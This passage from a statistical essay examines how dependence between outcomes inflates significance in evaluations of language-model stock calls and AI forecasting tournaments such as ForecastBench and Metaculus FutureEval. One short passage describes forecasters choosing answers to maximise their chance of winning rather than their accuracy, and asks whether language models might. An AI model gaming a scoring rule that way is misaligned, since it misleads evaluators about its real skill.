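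A majority vote gains almost nothing for the same reason. If three independent models are each right with probability $p$, at least two of them are right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. With the models' average accuracy of 60.1%, that would be 64.9%, but the actual majority was right 59.9% of the time. Zhang also derives the majority's accuracy for correlated models, by letting their shared chance of a hit vary from case to case according to a beta distribution:

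$$M(\rho)=\frac{p\,\big(p+\rho(1-p)\big)\big(3-2p+\rho(2p-1)\big)}{1+\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 60.9%. Most of the benefit of voting therefore disappears long before the models become identical.

The figure of 0.96 may exaggerate how similarly the models judge stocks. Two models that make the same call on the same stock and date must be right or wrong together, so the error correlation depends on how rarely their calls differ. Here two models differed only about 2% of the time, but models that nearly always say Buy would often agree even if they chose independently. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this, averages 0.64. The comparison also leaves out every case in which one of the models said Hold. For a significance test of these calls, 1.03 is still the relevant figure, because the variance depends on whether hits coincide, whatever the reason.

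Unanimous Buys beat the base rate by 8.6 points in calm markets and 7.0 points after a fall. Treating the 155 cases as independent gives a $z$ of about 2.0, but a $V$ of just over 1.5 would make the result insignificant even in a one-sided test.

### One standard error for stocks and dates

Clustering by date allows for stocks that move together on the same day, and Newey–West weights allow for windows that overlap in time. Driscoll and Kraay (1998), in *Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation With Spatially Dependent Panel Data*, combined the two. For a hit rate, the method starts from the same totals as a clustered standard error, with one total, $u_t$, for the deviations of all calls made on the same date. Besides squaring each total, it multiplies totals from nearby dates and gives those products Newey–West weights. With $L$ lags, the standard error is

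$$SE=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2+2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\right)\sum_t u_t\,u_{t-k}}.$$

If the overall hit rate is 50% and five of six calls on a date are right, the total for that date is +2, the five right calls minus the three expected. Multiplying the totals for two dates includes every pair of calls across those dates, such as a call on Apple on Monday and one on Nvidia on Thursday. Two-way clustering by company and date would miss that pair, because the calls share neither a company nor a date.

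The method works for very general forms of dependence between stocks, but only as the number of dates becomes large, so adding stocks can't make up for a short period. *Understanding Cross-sectional Dependence in Panel Data* (2018) argues that the Newey–West part of the method is often irrelevant when units are strongly correlated with one another, and that it then biases the variance estimate. That is a weak reason to drop the Newey–West lags here, since 20-day windows that start a day apart always overlap.

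Using too few lags is the more likely problem. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) simulated two equally accurate classifiers of sensor recordings, with test windows that overlapped by 75%. At a nominal level of 5%, an ordinary test gave a false positive 16.9% of the time, and a test with Newey–West weights did so 7.2% of the time. Their rule is to use at least twice as many lags as the overlap requires. Zhang uses 19 lags, the minimum for a 20-day horizon, which makes the standard error nearly a fifth too small when the calls are constant.

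### Two intervals that disagree

Zhang applies these standard errors to returns instead of hits. The signed return of a call is the stock's return for a Buy and the negative of that return for a Sell. Regressing the signed return on the Nasdaq-100's return over the same window gives a slope, called beta, and an intercept, called alpha. Alpha is the average signed return that the market doesn't explain.

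The most interesting case is Me2, a policy that follows GT-2's Buy calls and DeepSeek's Sell calls. It was right on 64.8% of 125 calls, for a binomial $z$ of 3.3. Its calls are split about evenly between Buys and Sells, so its luck rate is close to 50%. A rising market therefore can't explain the result, but dependence between outcomes might.

Zhang also calculates intervals with a moving-block bootstrap. It draws blocks of 20 consecutive dates, keeps all the calls on each date together, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled alphas as the interval. The table compares these with the Newey–West intervals, all in percent per 20 days.

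| Source | Alpha | Newey–West interval | Block-bootstrap interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 1.17 | −0.2 to 2.6 | −0.3 to 3.2 |
| Gemini | 1.33 | 0.3 to 2.4 | −0.1 to 2.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.97 | 0.1 to 3.9 | −0.4 to 3.3 |
| GT-2 | 4.99 | 3.5 to 6.5 | 0.9 to 6.1 |
| Me2 | 4.90 | 0.5 to 9.3 | −0.8 to 6.1 |

For a simple average, blocks of 20 dates and 19 Newey–West lags would give nearly the same variance. Yet for Me2, only the Newey–West interval excludes zero. The bootstrap interval is narrower, at 7.0 points compared with 8.7, but it includes zero because it lies lower, extending from 5.7 points below the estimate to 1.2 above it.

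The Newey–West interval is always symmetric around the estimate, whereas the bootstrap interval depends on where the resampled alphas fall. Several things could have lowered those alphas. Each resample has its own beta, and Me2's Buys have a beta of 1.66 while its Sells have a beta of −1.56, so a different mix of dates can change both beta and alpha. Moving blocks also give less weight to dates near the ends of the record. Finally, Me2 made its calls on only 85 dates, so if the blocks are drawn from those dates, each resample contains only four or five blocks.

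The same resamples can also support the opposite conclusion. Another common method treats the gap between each resampled alpha and the actual one as an estimate of the error, and subtracts it from the actual alpha. That would give an interval from 3.7 to 10.6, far above zero. Neither interval is reliable when two standard methods differ this much on the same resamples.

The Newey–West result for Me2's alpha isn't robust either. Its $t$-ratio of 2.2 is above the usual critical value of 1.96 but below the fixed-b critical value, which is about 2.7 counting only Me2's 85 call dates and about 2.3 counting all the ledger's dates.

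GT-2's Newey–West interval looks too narrow. The 115 signed returns have a standard deviation of 20.8 points, so their average would have a standard error of 1.9 points if they were independent, but the reported standard error of alpha is only 0.77. Removing the market's influence lowers the standard error, but the index would have to explain about 84% of the variance in returns to lower it that far. That is implausible for individual stocks, and overlap should have made the standard error larger. With 19 lags and only 72 call dates, negative autocovariances at the longer lags have probably cancelled much of the estimated variance.

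### Two winning stocks and one sell-off

Testing a trading policy on its daily portfolio returns avoids overlapping windows, because each day's return counts once, however long the positions last. Zhang also runs this test and finds that Me2's alpha is 51% a year, with a $t$-ratio of 2.00. Nearly all of it comes from Micron and AMD, and without those two stocks the alpha is −8% a year.

Zhang also kept the dates and sizes of Me2's trades and replaced the stocks with random ones. Only 1% of the random versions had an alpha as high as the real one. For the 22 purchases after 26 July, when the current rules took effect, 28% of the random versions did. This test compares stocks over the same dates, so a rise in the whole market can't produce a false positive. But the 1% doesn't account for Zhang having developed Me2's rules on the same ledger, trying at least eight versions of them without recording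 the exact number.

The record covers one market over nine months, with a single large sell-off in October and November. Zhang built the system, chose the stocks, designed the policy and selected the tests, so an independent replication would be especially valuable. Me2's alpha falls to −0.67% per 20 days after adjustment for standard investment factors such as company size and momentum, but that analysis covers only the 87 calls whose windows ended by 30 September, before the sell-off.

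### How other trading studies handle overlap

The most direct solution is to keep only windows that don't overlap, but this can leave very few. *One Basket, Many Experts* (2026) first tested a system for recommending financial assets on ten six-month windows that started two weeks apart. A retest used six windows that didn't overlap. The average gain in risk-adjusted return was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The paper estimates that detecting the gain reliably would take about 25 such windows, or more than a decade of data.

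Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, instead used daily portfolio returns to test whether language models trade better when they use more computation for reasoning. They started with 808,800 predictions for US stocks in 2024. Each portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest-ranked, and held both positions for five days. They reduced the predictions to 241 daily differences in return between portfolios with more and less reasoning. They used Newey–West standard errors with five lags and checked the results with blocks of 5, 10 and 20 days. They found no reliable benefit with either method in any of nine comparisons.

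The methods agreed better here than in Zhang's study, probably because a plain average of 241 daily differences is easier to estimate than an alpha from 125 calls. In a smaller test with 68 dates, the two intervals for DeepSeek had the same width, but the bootstrap interval was 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day lower. Me2 showed the same kind of shift, but for DeepSeek both intervals were below zero.

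*Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?* (Fatouros and Metaxas, 2026) avoids overlapping windows by scoring each monthly stock rating on the following month's return. The ratings come from MarketSenseAI, a system of several language-model agents, and Fatouros and Metaxas work for the company behind it. The system rated 467 S&P 500 companies live on 19 monthly dates, producing 8,873 ratings. Fatouros and Metaxas treat statistics that pool all the ratings as only a rough guide.

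The stocks rated "strong buy" returned an average of 2.18% a month, against 1.15% for all the stocks. Fatouros and Metaxas compared this with 10,000 sets of random portfolios that had the same dates and number of stocks, and only 0.3% of the sets did as well. But the strong buys beat the average stock in 11 of the 19 months, and 19 fair coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about a third of the time. A $t$-test on the 19 monthly differences gives a one-sided p-value of about 10%.

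The tests disagree because stocks within a month are still dependent. A random portfolio is spread across industries, while the system's picks tend to share industries and themes, so they move together more. The strong buys' returns fell outside the middle 90% of random portfolios in 11 of the 19 months, compared with about two expected by chance. Three of those 11 were unusually bad months. Judging by the monthly differences, the true variance of the average excess return is about 4.5 times what the random portfolios imply. The study's own estimate of alpha, based on the 19 monthly returns, has a p-value of 0.17.

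## Checking claims from AI forecasting tournaments

Many questions in forecasting tournaments share a cause, even though they cover elections, wars, interest rates and sport and so look much more like independent trials than daily calls on 24 stocks do. The shared cause isn't always apparent from the questions' dates.

### Many questions from few sources

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on the probabilities they give to future events. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series.

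*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* lists the sources of 6,402 ForecastBench questions. Of these, 3,220 come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. They ask whether a country will have more events of some type over 30 days than its average over the previous 360 days, or more than ten times that average. An escalating war can make the answer to many of these questions "yes" at the same time. Another 509 ask whether a stock or other financial series will close higher on a later date, so a general rise in share prices could determine the answers to many of them. If the scores on every pair of ACLED questions had a correlation of only 0.01, all 3,220 would carry about as much information as 97 independent questions.

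ForecastBench also scores each dataset question at up to eight dates. Suppose a question asks whether a price will be higher than it is today, and each date is twice as far away as the one before. If the price follows a random walk and the forecaster gives the same answer for every date, hits at neighbouring dates have a correlation of 0.5 by the arcsine law. The eight answers then give about as much information about the forecaster's accuracy as 2.7 independent ones.

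Even questions on unrelated topics cover the same months. A pandemic or a financial crisis could change the answers to most of them, so clustering by topic or data source would miss some of the dependence.

### Scoring probabilities instead of hits

Tournament forecasters give probabilities, and scoring these only as right or wrong discards most of the information. An evaluator who counts any probability of at least 50% as a "yes" gives 51% the same credit as 99%. On events with a 5% chance, someone who always says "no" is right 95% of the time.

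The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

This is lowest when $q=p$, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because every $q$ on the same side of 50% as $p$ has the same expected accuracy.

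Brier scores give little weight to skill on rare events. In an example from *Pitfalls*, 50 questions have a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 have a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the others scores 0.125 (lower is better). A forecaster with no skill on the rare events, but enough skill on the others to lower their average score on those from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 overall.

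The corrections for dependence (cluster totals, HAC estimates and block resampling) work the same way for Brier scores as for hits, except that the evaluator estimates the variance from the scores. The binomial formula doesn't apply because a Brier score can take any value from 0 to 1.

To compare two forecasters who report $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the same question, the evaluator uses the loss differential:

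$$(q_1-y)^2-(q_2-y)^2=(q_1-q_2)(q_1+q_2-2y).$$

Once both forecasts are made, only the outcome $y$ can vary, and its effect on the comparison is proportional to $q_1-q_2$. Questions on which the forecasters agree therefore add nothing to the comparison. Dependence increases the variance if the forecasters disagree in the same direction on questions whose outcomes are positively correlated.

The US Senate elections of November 2026 are an example. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores on 16 races of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, counting Alaska, then undecided, as a Democratic win. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and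 all four Democrats won. Those four races account for about four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead. A national swing toward the Republicans could have reversed several of the results together, so the 16 races are closer to one test of a lean toward the Democrats than to 16 tests of skill.

### Betting on one hidden event

*Pitfalls* uses coins to show how a forecaster can exploit this kind of dependence to win a tournament. A hidden first toss determines whether every later coin has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Both cases are equally likely, so the honest forecast for each later toss is 50%. The table compares this forecast with those of two forecasters who bet on the first toss. *Pitfalls* uses a logarithmic score, but the expected Brier scores shown here give the same ranking.

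| Forecast of heads | Coins favour heads | Coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always two-thirds | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Always one-third | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but would win only about 4% of the time in a contest of 100 tosses among these three.

More tosses make the problem worse. Any two tosses have a correlation of only 1/9, but for 100 tosses that gives a $V$ of 12. A test that treats the tosses as independent would typically give the lucky gambler a $z$ of about 1.8 over the honest forecaster after 100 tosses, and 3.5 after 400. An evaluator can't estimate the true variance from this contest alone, because all its tosses form a single cluster.

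People use this strategy. *Pitfalls* quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar, since their forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. But even if none does so deliberately, when many systems with different biases enter a tournament, the one whose bias happens to match events will rank first.

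*Pitfalls* proposes testing forecasters on several periods that don't overlap. The evaluator has to move the information cutoff as well as the dates on which questions resolve, so that an event such as the 2024 presidential election is unknown to the forecaster in only one of the periods. A forecaster whose information ends in September 2024 doesn't know who will win that election, whether the questions resolve in spring or autumn 2025.

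In the coin example, suppose each period has its own hidden toss and a large number of questions. A forecaster who always bets on heads then has a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster over one period, 12.5% over three, and about 5% over ten.

### What the parity claim compares

The best-known recent claim about AI forecasting comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The institute found that the top AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

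The humans and the AI systems answered different questions. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters made forecasts once, for a round dated 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved, and ForecastBench had also scored the superforecasters on 521 dataset questions. That figure probably counts a question once for each resolution date, in which case it could cover as few as 66 different questions. AI entries had answered up to 3,076 market questions from other rounds.

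ForecastBench therefore has to adjust for difficulty. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two methods. For a market question, the institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their market questions and the market averaged 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. These scores are average loss differentials against the market, so a surprise that caught both the forecaster and the market partly cancels out.

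Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a two-way fixed effects model instead. The model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy, the question's difficulty and noise, and estimates all the accuracies and difficulties together. This requires some forecasters to have answered questions from more than one round. The superforecasters didn't, so their 2024 questions can be linked to the 2026 questions only through AI systems, by a chain of comparisons that gets longer over time.

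The leaderboard converts the adjusted scores into a Brier Index, on which higher is better. The conversion depends on the average difficulty of all market questions so far, so the index can change even if nobody makes a new forecast. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August, Cassi led them 76.6 to 75.6. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' adjusted score had not changed. Their index fell 4.7 points because the average market question had become harder. Significance tests should use the adjusted Brier scores rather than index values from different dates.

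### What a p-value of 0.41 shows

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-sided bootstrap p-value of 0.41 for the null hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems are between 0.14 and 0.16. A p-value of 0.41 means that the observed gap is only about a quarter of a standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The true gap could still be large if the standard error is large.

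Dominus's intervals for the market questions imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each side. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is 0.0047, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. Both ends of that interval are further from zero than the superforecasters' advantage over the market price, which is 0.0173. The comparison is therefore compatible with Cassi's system being either much better or much worse than the superforecasters.

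Ignoring serial dependence makes the evidence that a forecaster beats chance look too strong. Correcting for it increases the standard error, which also raises the p-value in a test of whether two forecasters differ. That seems to support a claim that they are indistinguishable, even though the data contain less information than independent outcomes would. To show parity, an evaluator would have to decide in advance what gap in accuracy is small enough to ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin.

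The result depends on what the bootstrap resamples, which the institute's announcement doesn't specify. Resampling single questions treats them as independent. Resampling events, each with all the questions that depend on it, would allow for hidden causes such as an election. Resampling whole rounds would also allow for the months that questions share, but the superforecasters took part in only one round, so no bootstrap can show how they would have done in another.

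That round also coincided with Joe Biden's withdrawal from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024, so the same news could affect any questions in the set about American politics.

The institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time, and that results may shift as more questions resolve. Many confidence intervals also overlap substantially, which the institute considers more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Some later accounts make stronger claims. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), for example, cites the announcement as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance".

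### Many entries and one human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the claim compares steadily improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, instead of discussing questions in teams as they normally do, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but its description of the human forecasts matches the institute's caveats.

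Another objection, from a forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that with enough evaluations, some AI system will eventually beat the human benchmark by chance. Suppose 20 systems are equally good and their scores have independent errors. The best score will on average be 1.87 standard errors better than the expected score they all share. With a standard error of 0.009, that is about 0.017, as large as the superforecasters' advantage over the market. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the systems answer the same questions, the expected gain from luck falls to about 0.012.

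Correlated errors don't make a large number of successful entries more convincing, though. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. The institute compared all 17 with the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every submission looks better by comparison. Even if the systems' own errors were independent and as large as the superforecasters', the score differences in any two comparisons would have a correlation of 0.5.

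Dominus applied a stricter standard to the market questions, testing whether each of 527 entries had beaten the price that ForecastBench showed to forecasters. Testing so many entries produces false positives by chance, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5%. After correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better.

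Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) clearly beat the price. Dominus considers these uncorrected values fair because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had the top score on largely the same record. The system's p-value therefore still needs adjusting for selection.

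Dominus's bootstrap also resamples questions individually. For the superforecasters, a $V$ of 1.7 would raise the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.05. Groups of eight related questions with an ICC of 0.1 would produce that much inflation.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices, and notes that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus's figures suggest that copying can't fully explain the top results. ForecastBench gives forecasters a price from ten days before the due date but measures difficulty by the price on the due date, which is more accurate. Someone who copied the older price would have an adjusted score of about +0.008, compared with Cassi's −0.022. A system could still start from the price and make small improvements, as some superforecasters did. Beating the price would then be evidence of skill, but the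 adjusted score would measure that skill better than the raw score.

### Bots and professionals on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the FutureEval tournaments, which avoid the problem of the old human baseline. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of ten bots answer the same questions in the same season, and neither team can see the other's forecasts. If an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the Pros' probability. A bot forecast of 60% against a Pro forecast of 50% would then earn about 18 points.

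*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team averaged −1.25 points on 99 questions in the spring 2026 season, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. For the summer season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.935.

The summer result leaves a wider range of possible differences between the teams than the spring result, even though its p-value may look like stronger evidence that they are equal. An average of −0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring, so the summer interval extends about six points on either side of the average.

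The spring results also show how much the choice of score can matter. According to Metaculus, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, and a binomial test of that share against 50% would give a p-value below 1%. But the bots often won by larger margins, which brought the average score difference close to zero. The binomial test uses only how often each side won, while the $t$-test on scores tests the average difference and so takes the margins into account.

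### How Metaculus weights related questions

In 2024, Metaculus proposed giving less weight to questions that are likely to resolve together. One of its examples is a set of 15 questions on which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the disease spread, many of the answers would be "yes", and if it didn't, nearly all would be "no". For a group of $N$ logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed several thresholds, Metaculus gives each question a weight of

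$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

Metaculus gives a repeated question a weight of 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third time. It then uses the sum of the weights as the number of questions in a $t$-test.

The last column of the table gives the ICC implied by these weights. It is the value at which the cluster formula gives a group an effective sample size equal to its total weight.

| Questions in group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ICC |
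|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

The rule treats pairs as near-duplicates and large groups as much more loosely connected. That may be reasonable for some tournaments, but the data don't determine the weights, and Metaculus acknowledges that they involve judgement. One advantage is that an evaluator can set them before any question resolves, without estimating a correlation from a few groups.

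Weights also change the scores themselves, whereas a clustered standard error changes only the estimate of their uncertainty. In the 2024 tournament, weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th place, partly because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms, and moved another from 18th to 36th.

Metaculus checked its weighted $t$-test with a weighted bootstrap and found that the two mostly agreed. This was a useful check on the effect of outliers, but not on dependence. The bootstrap draws individual questions with probabilities proportional to the same weights, so if the weights understate a correlation, both methods produce intervals that are too narrow. Drawing whole groups of related questions would be a better check on dependence.

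In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave less weight to some of the questions that only bots answered. The 99 questions that the Pros also answered all had a weight of 1, so the main comparison treated them as independent. A $V$ of 1.5 would widen the comparison's interval to about −5.7 to 3.2, and the result would still be too close to call.

The bots' improvement over time is much more robust. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. The rise to −1.25 is about four standard errors if questions are independent, and it would still be significant at the 5% level if $V$ were 4 in both seasons. Both tournaments used live questions, so the bots could not have known the answers in advance.

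Metaculus picks the ten bots for the team by their scores on the bot-only questions, then compares the team with the Pros on the shared ones. This removes the bias toward lucky bots that comes from choosing and testing them on the same questions. However, both sets of questions come from the same months, so a bot that guessed right about a major event could benefit in both. Choosing the team by the previous season's results would protect against this too, although bots can change a lot between seasons.

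Dependence is a bigger problem for a smaller comparison in the spring analysis. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots in which one version of a model used more reasoning than the other, and the higher-reasoning version won every time. If the eight results were independent fair coin tosses, the probability of eight wins would be 0.4%. But as Metaculus points out, the pairs answered the same questions. If more reasoning led all eight models to change their forecasts in similar ways, the eight wins could come from a few questions on which those changes happened to help.

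### Prediction markets on one war

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, studied whether English-language news makes language models overestimate Russia's chances of capturing Ukrainian territory. They asked models to predict price movements in 111 Polymarket markets, 65 of them about territory. For each market, the models made predictions from about eight starting dates, with a median gap of about 16 days, and looked up to seven days ahead.

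They report that neighbouring seven-day windows overlap by about 44%, but windows that start 16 days apart don't overlap. They would have to start less than seven days apart to do so. The 44% seems to be seven divided by 16, which is the share of the time between starting dates that each window covers.

Their solution is still sensible, because predictions about the same city are probably related even if the windows are separate. They averaged the results for each market and ran their main tests on the 65 averages. The correlation between predictions in the same market ranged from 0.008 for one model to 0.141 for another. With eight predictions per market, $V$ is between about 1.1 and 2.0. Adding news and other English-language material raised the predicted chance of capture by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini. Both increases remained significant after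 a correction for eight tests.

Khandoga and colleagues also report that when this material pushed a prediction upward, the push was wrong 64–72% of the time, with a p-value below one in a million. This result is weaker than it looks, because the binomial test appears to count individual predictions rather than market averages, and 50% may be the wrong null hypothesis. Only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes". The price of a market that resolves "no" has to fall eventually, so even random upward pushes could be wrong more than half the time.

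The small number of captures also matters for the separate finding that Polymarket itself overestimated Russian success by 3.5 percentage points. The test behind this finding treats 382 price readings as independent, but they come from only 65 markets. Across 65 markets, 3.5 points is about two captures, so two more would have removed most of the gap. All 65 markets also concern the same war over the same year. A successful offensive or a ceasefire could have changed the outcome in many of the cities together, so even the 65 market averages may not be independent.

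## Planning a test with enough independent outcomes

An evaluator can calculate how many calls a test needs before the first forecast. Let $p_0$ be the hit rate under the null hypothesis and $p_1$ the true hit rate that the test should be able to detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of calls is about

$$n=V\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

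The 1.645 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Medical researchers use the same approach for trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, call it the simplest method available but warn that the assumptions behind a single design effect don't always hold.

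If calls are independent, $V$ is 1, and detecting a hit rate of 55% against a null of 50% takes about 616 calls. A hit rate of 60% takes 152, while 52% takes about 3,860. The null matters as much as the hit rate. A model with a true hit rate of 58% needs about 240 calls against a null of 50%, but nearly 3,800 against a fixed benchmark of 56%.

The next table gives the requirement for 20-day forecasts of a market with independent, normal returns, for a hit rate of 55% against 50%.

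| Design | $V$ | Calls needed | Years of data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One call every 20 days | 1.0 | 616 | 49 |
| Daily, nearly constant calls | 14.6 | 9,000 | 36 |
| Daily, balanced, 10% chance of switching | 5.6 | 3,450 | 14 |
| Daily, balanced, no pattern | 1.0 | 616 | 2.5 |

### What overlapping windows add

With one call every 20 days, the windows share no days and the binomial test is exact under the coin-toss null. But a year of data then has only 13 calls, and the forecaster needs at least ten hits for significance at the 5% level. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 55% would reach ten only about 9% of the time. The evaluator also has to choose the date of the first call in advance, because there are 20 possible schedules and the best of them will look good by luck.

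Keeping the overlapping windows shortens the required record from 49 years to 36 if the calls rarely change. This gain exists only because a hit rate ignores the size of each move. For average returns, a constant call has a $V$ of exactly 20, so starting a new 20-day window each day adds nothing. The average return over these windows is 20 times the average daily return, apart from the effect of days near either end of the record.

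Overlapping windows add much more information when the calls change often, because each change tests the forecaster on a different bet. Keeping only one call in 20 would discard most of that information.

Stock market forecasts are usually closer to the constant case. Suppose someone uses a valuation ratio with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.99 to forecast five-year returns, and has 50 years of data, or ten separate five-year windows. By the product rule for $V$, 600 overlapping monthly forecasts are equivalent to only about 12 independent ones. *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) found that the estimated relation between a predictor and long-horizon returns is also biased in small samples, and that the bias is larger with overlapping returns even though there are more observations.

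Engel and Wu's *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century* (2023) shows how misleading a test with few independent outcomes can be. It used exchange rates from January 1999 to March 2020, which cover only four separate five-year windows. The dollar's current level seemed to explain 76% of the variation in its average change over the next five years. Tests of forecasts at horizons of one to five years were highly significant even after a correction for serial correlation. But such results were common enough in simulated random walks that Engel and Wu could not reject the hypothesis that the dollar follows one.

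When calls rarely change, separate windows work well for hit rates. They lose about a quarter of the information, but the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the dependence. When calls change often, it is better to keep every forecast and correct the standard error, provided the record is many times longer than the horizon.

### The floor that clusters set

For questions in clusters of ten with an ICC of 0.1, $V$ is 1.9, so the 616 independent questions become about 1,170, spread over 117 events. Writing more questions about fewer events soon stops working. With 30 events, the standard error of the hit rate can't fall below

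$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.1}{30}}\approx2.9\text{ percentage points},$$

however many questions there are. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 55% would then pass the test only about 53% of the time, and the lowest hit rate that the test could detect with 80% power is about 57%.

Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials with a fixed number*, give a simple check for this problem. The number of clusters has to exceed the independent sample size multiplied by the ICC. Here that is $616\times0.1=61.6$, so 62 events are the least that could suffice. The requirement falls quickly with a few more events:

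| Events | Questions per event | Total questions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 62 | about 1,400 | about 86,000 |
| 70 | 66 | 4,620 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 117 | 10 | 1,170 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 |
| 616 | 1 | 616 |

Hemming and colleagues apply their check to a trial of support workers for new mothers, which had 20 teams of midwives in each arm. The trial was designed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, which takes 385 women per arm if their outcomes are independent. With an ICC of 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough. With an ICC of 0.07, which similar trials had also found, the check requires at least 27 teams per arm. At that ICC, the smallest rise that 20 teams per arm could detect was about 12 percentage points, no matter how many women took part.

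The check assumes clusters of equal size. If the standard deviation of cluster sizes equals their mean, as when a few major elections supply most of the questions, the minimum number of events doubles from 62 to 124.

The number of questions needed to compare two models depends on how often exactly one of them is right. To detect a gap of three percentage points in a two-sided test with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 1,740 independent questions if this happens on 20% of them, and about 860 if it happens on 10%. The software by Chandrahas includes a power calculator for this. The calculator can account for questions that are hard for both models, but not for clusters, so the evaluator still has to multiply its result by the $V$ of the score differences.

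### Choosing the number of sources

The ICC is the hardest number to estimate in advance. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can provide it. In one of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, each school mathematics template has many variants. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on this benchmark, reducing the number of templates while keeping the number of problems at 100.

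| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

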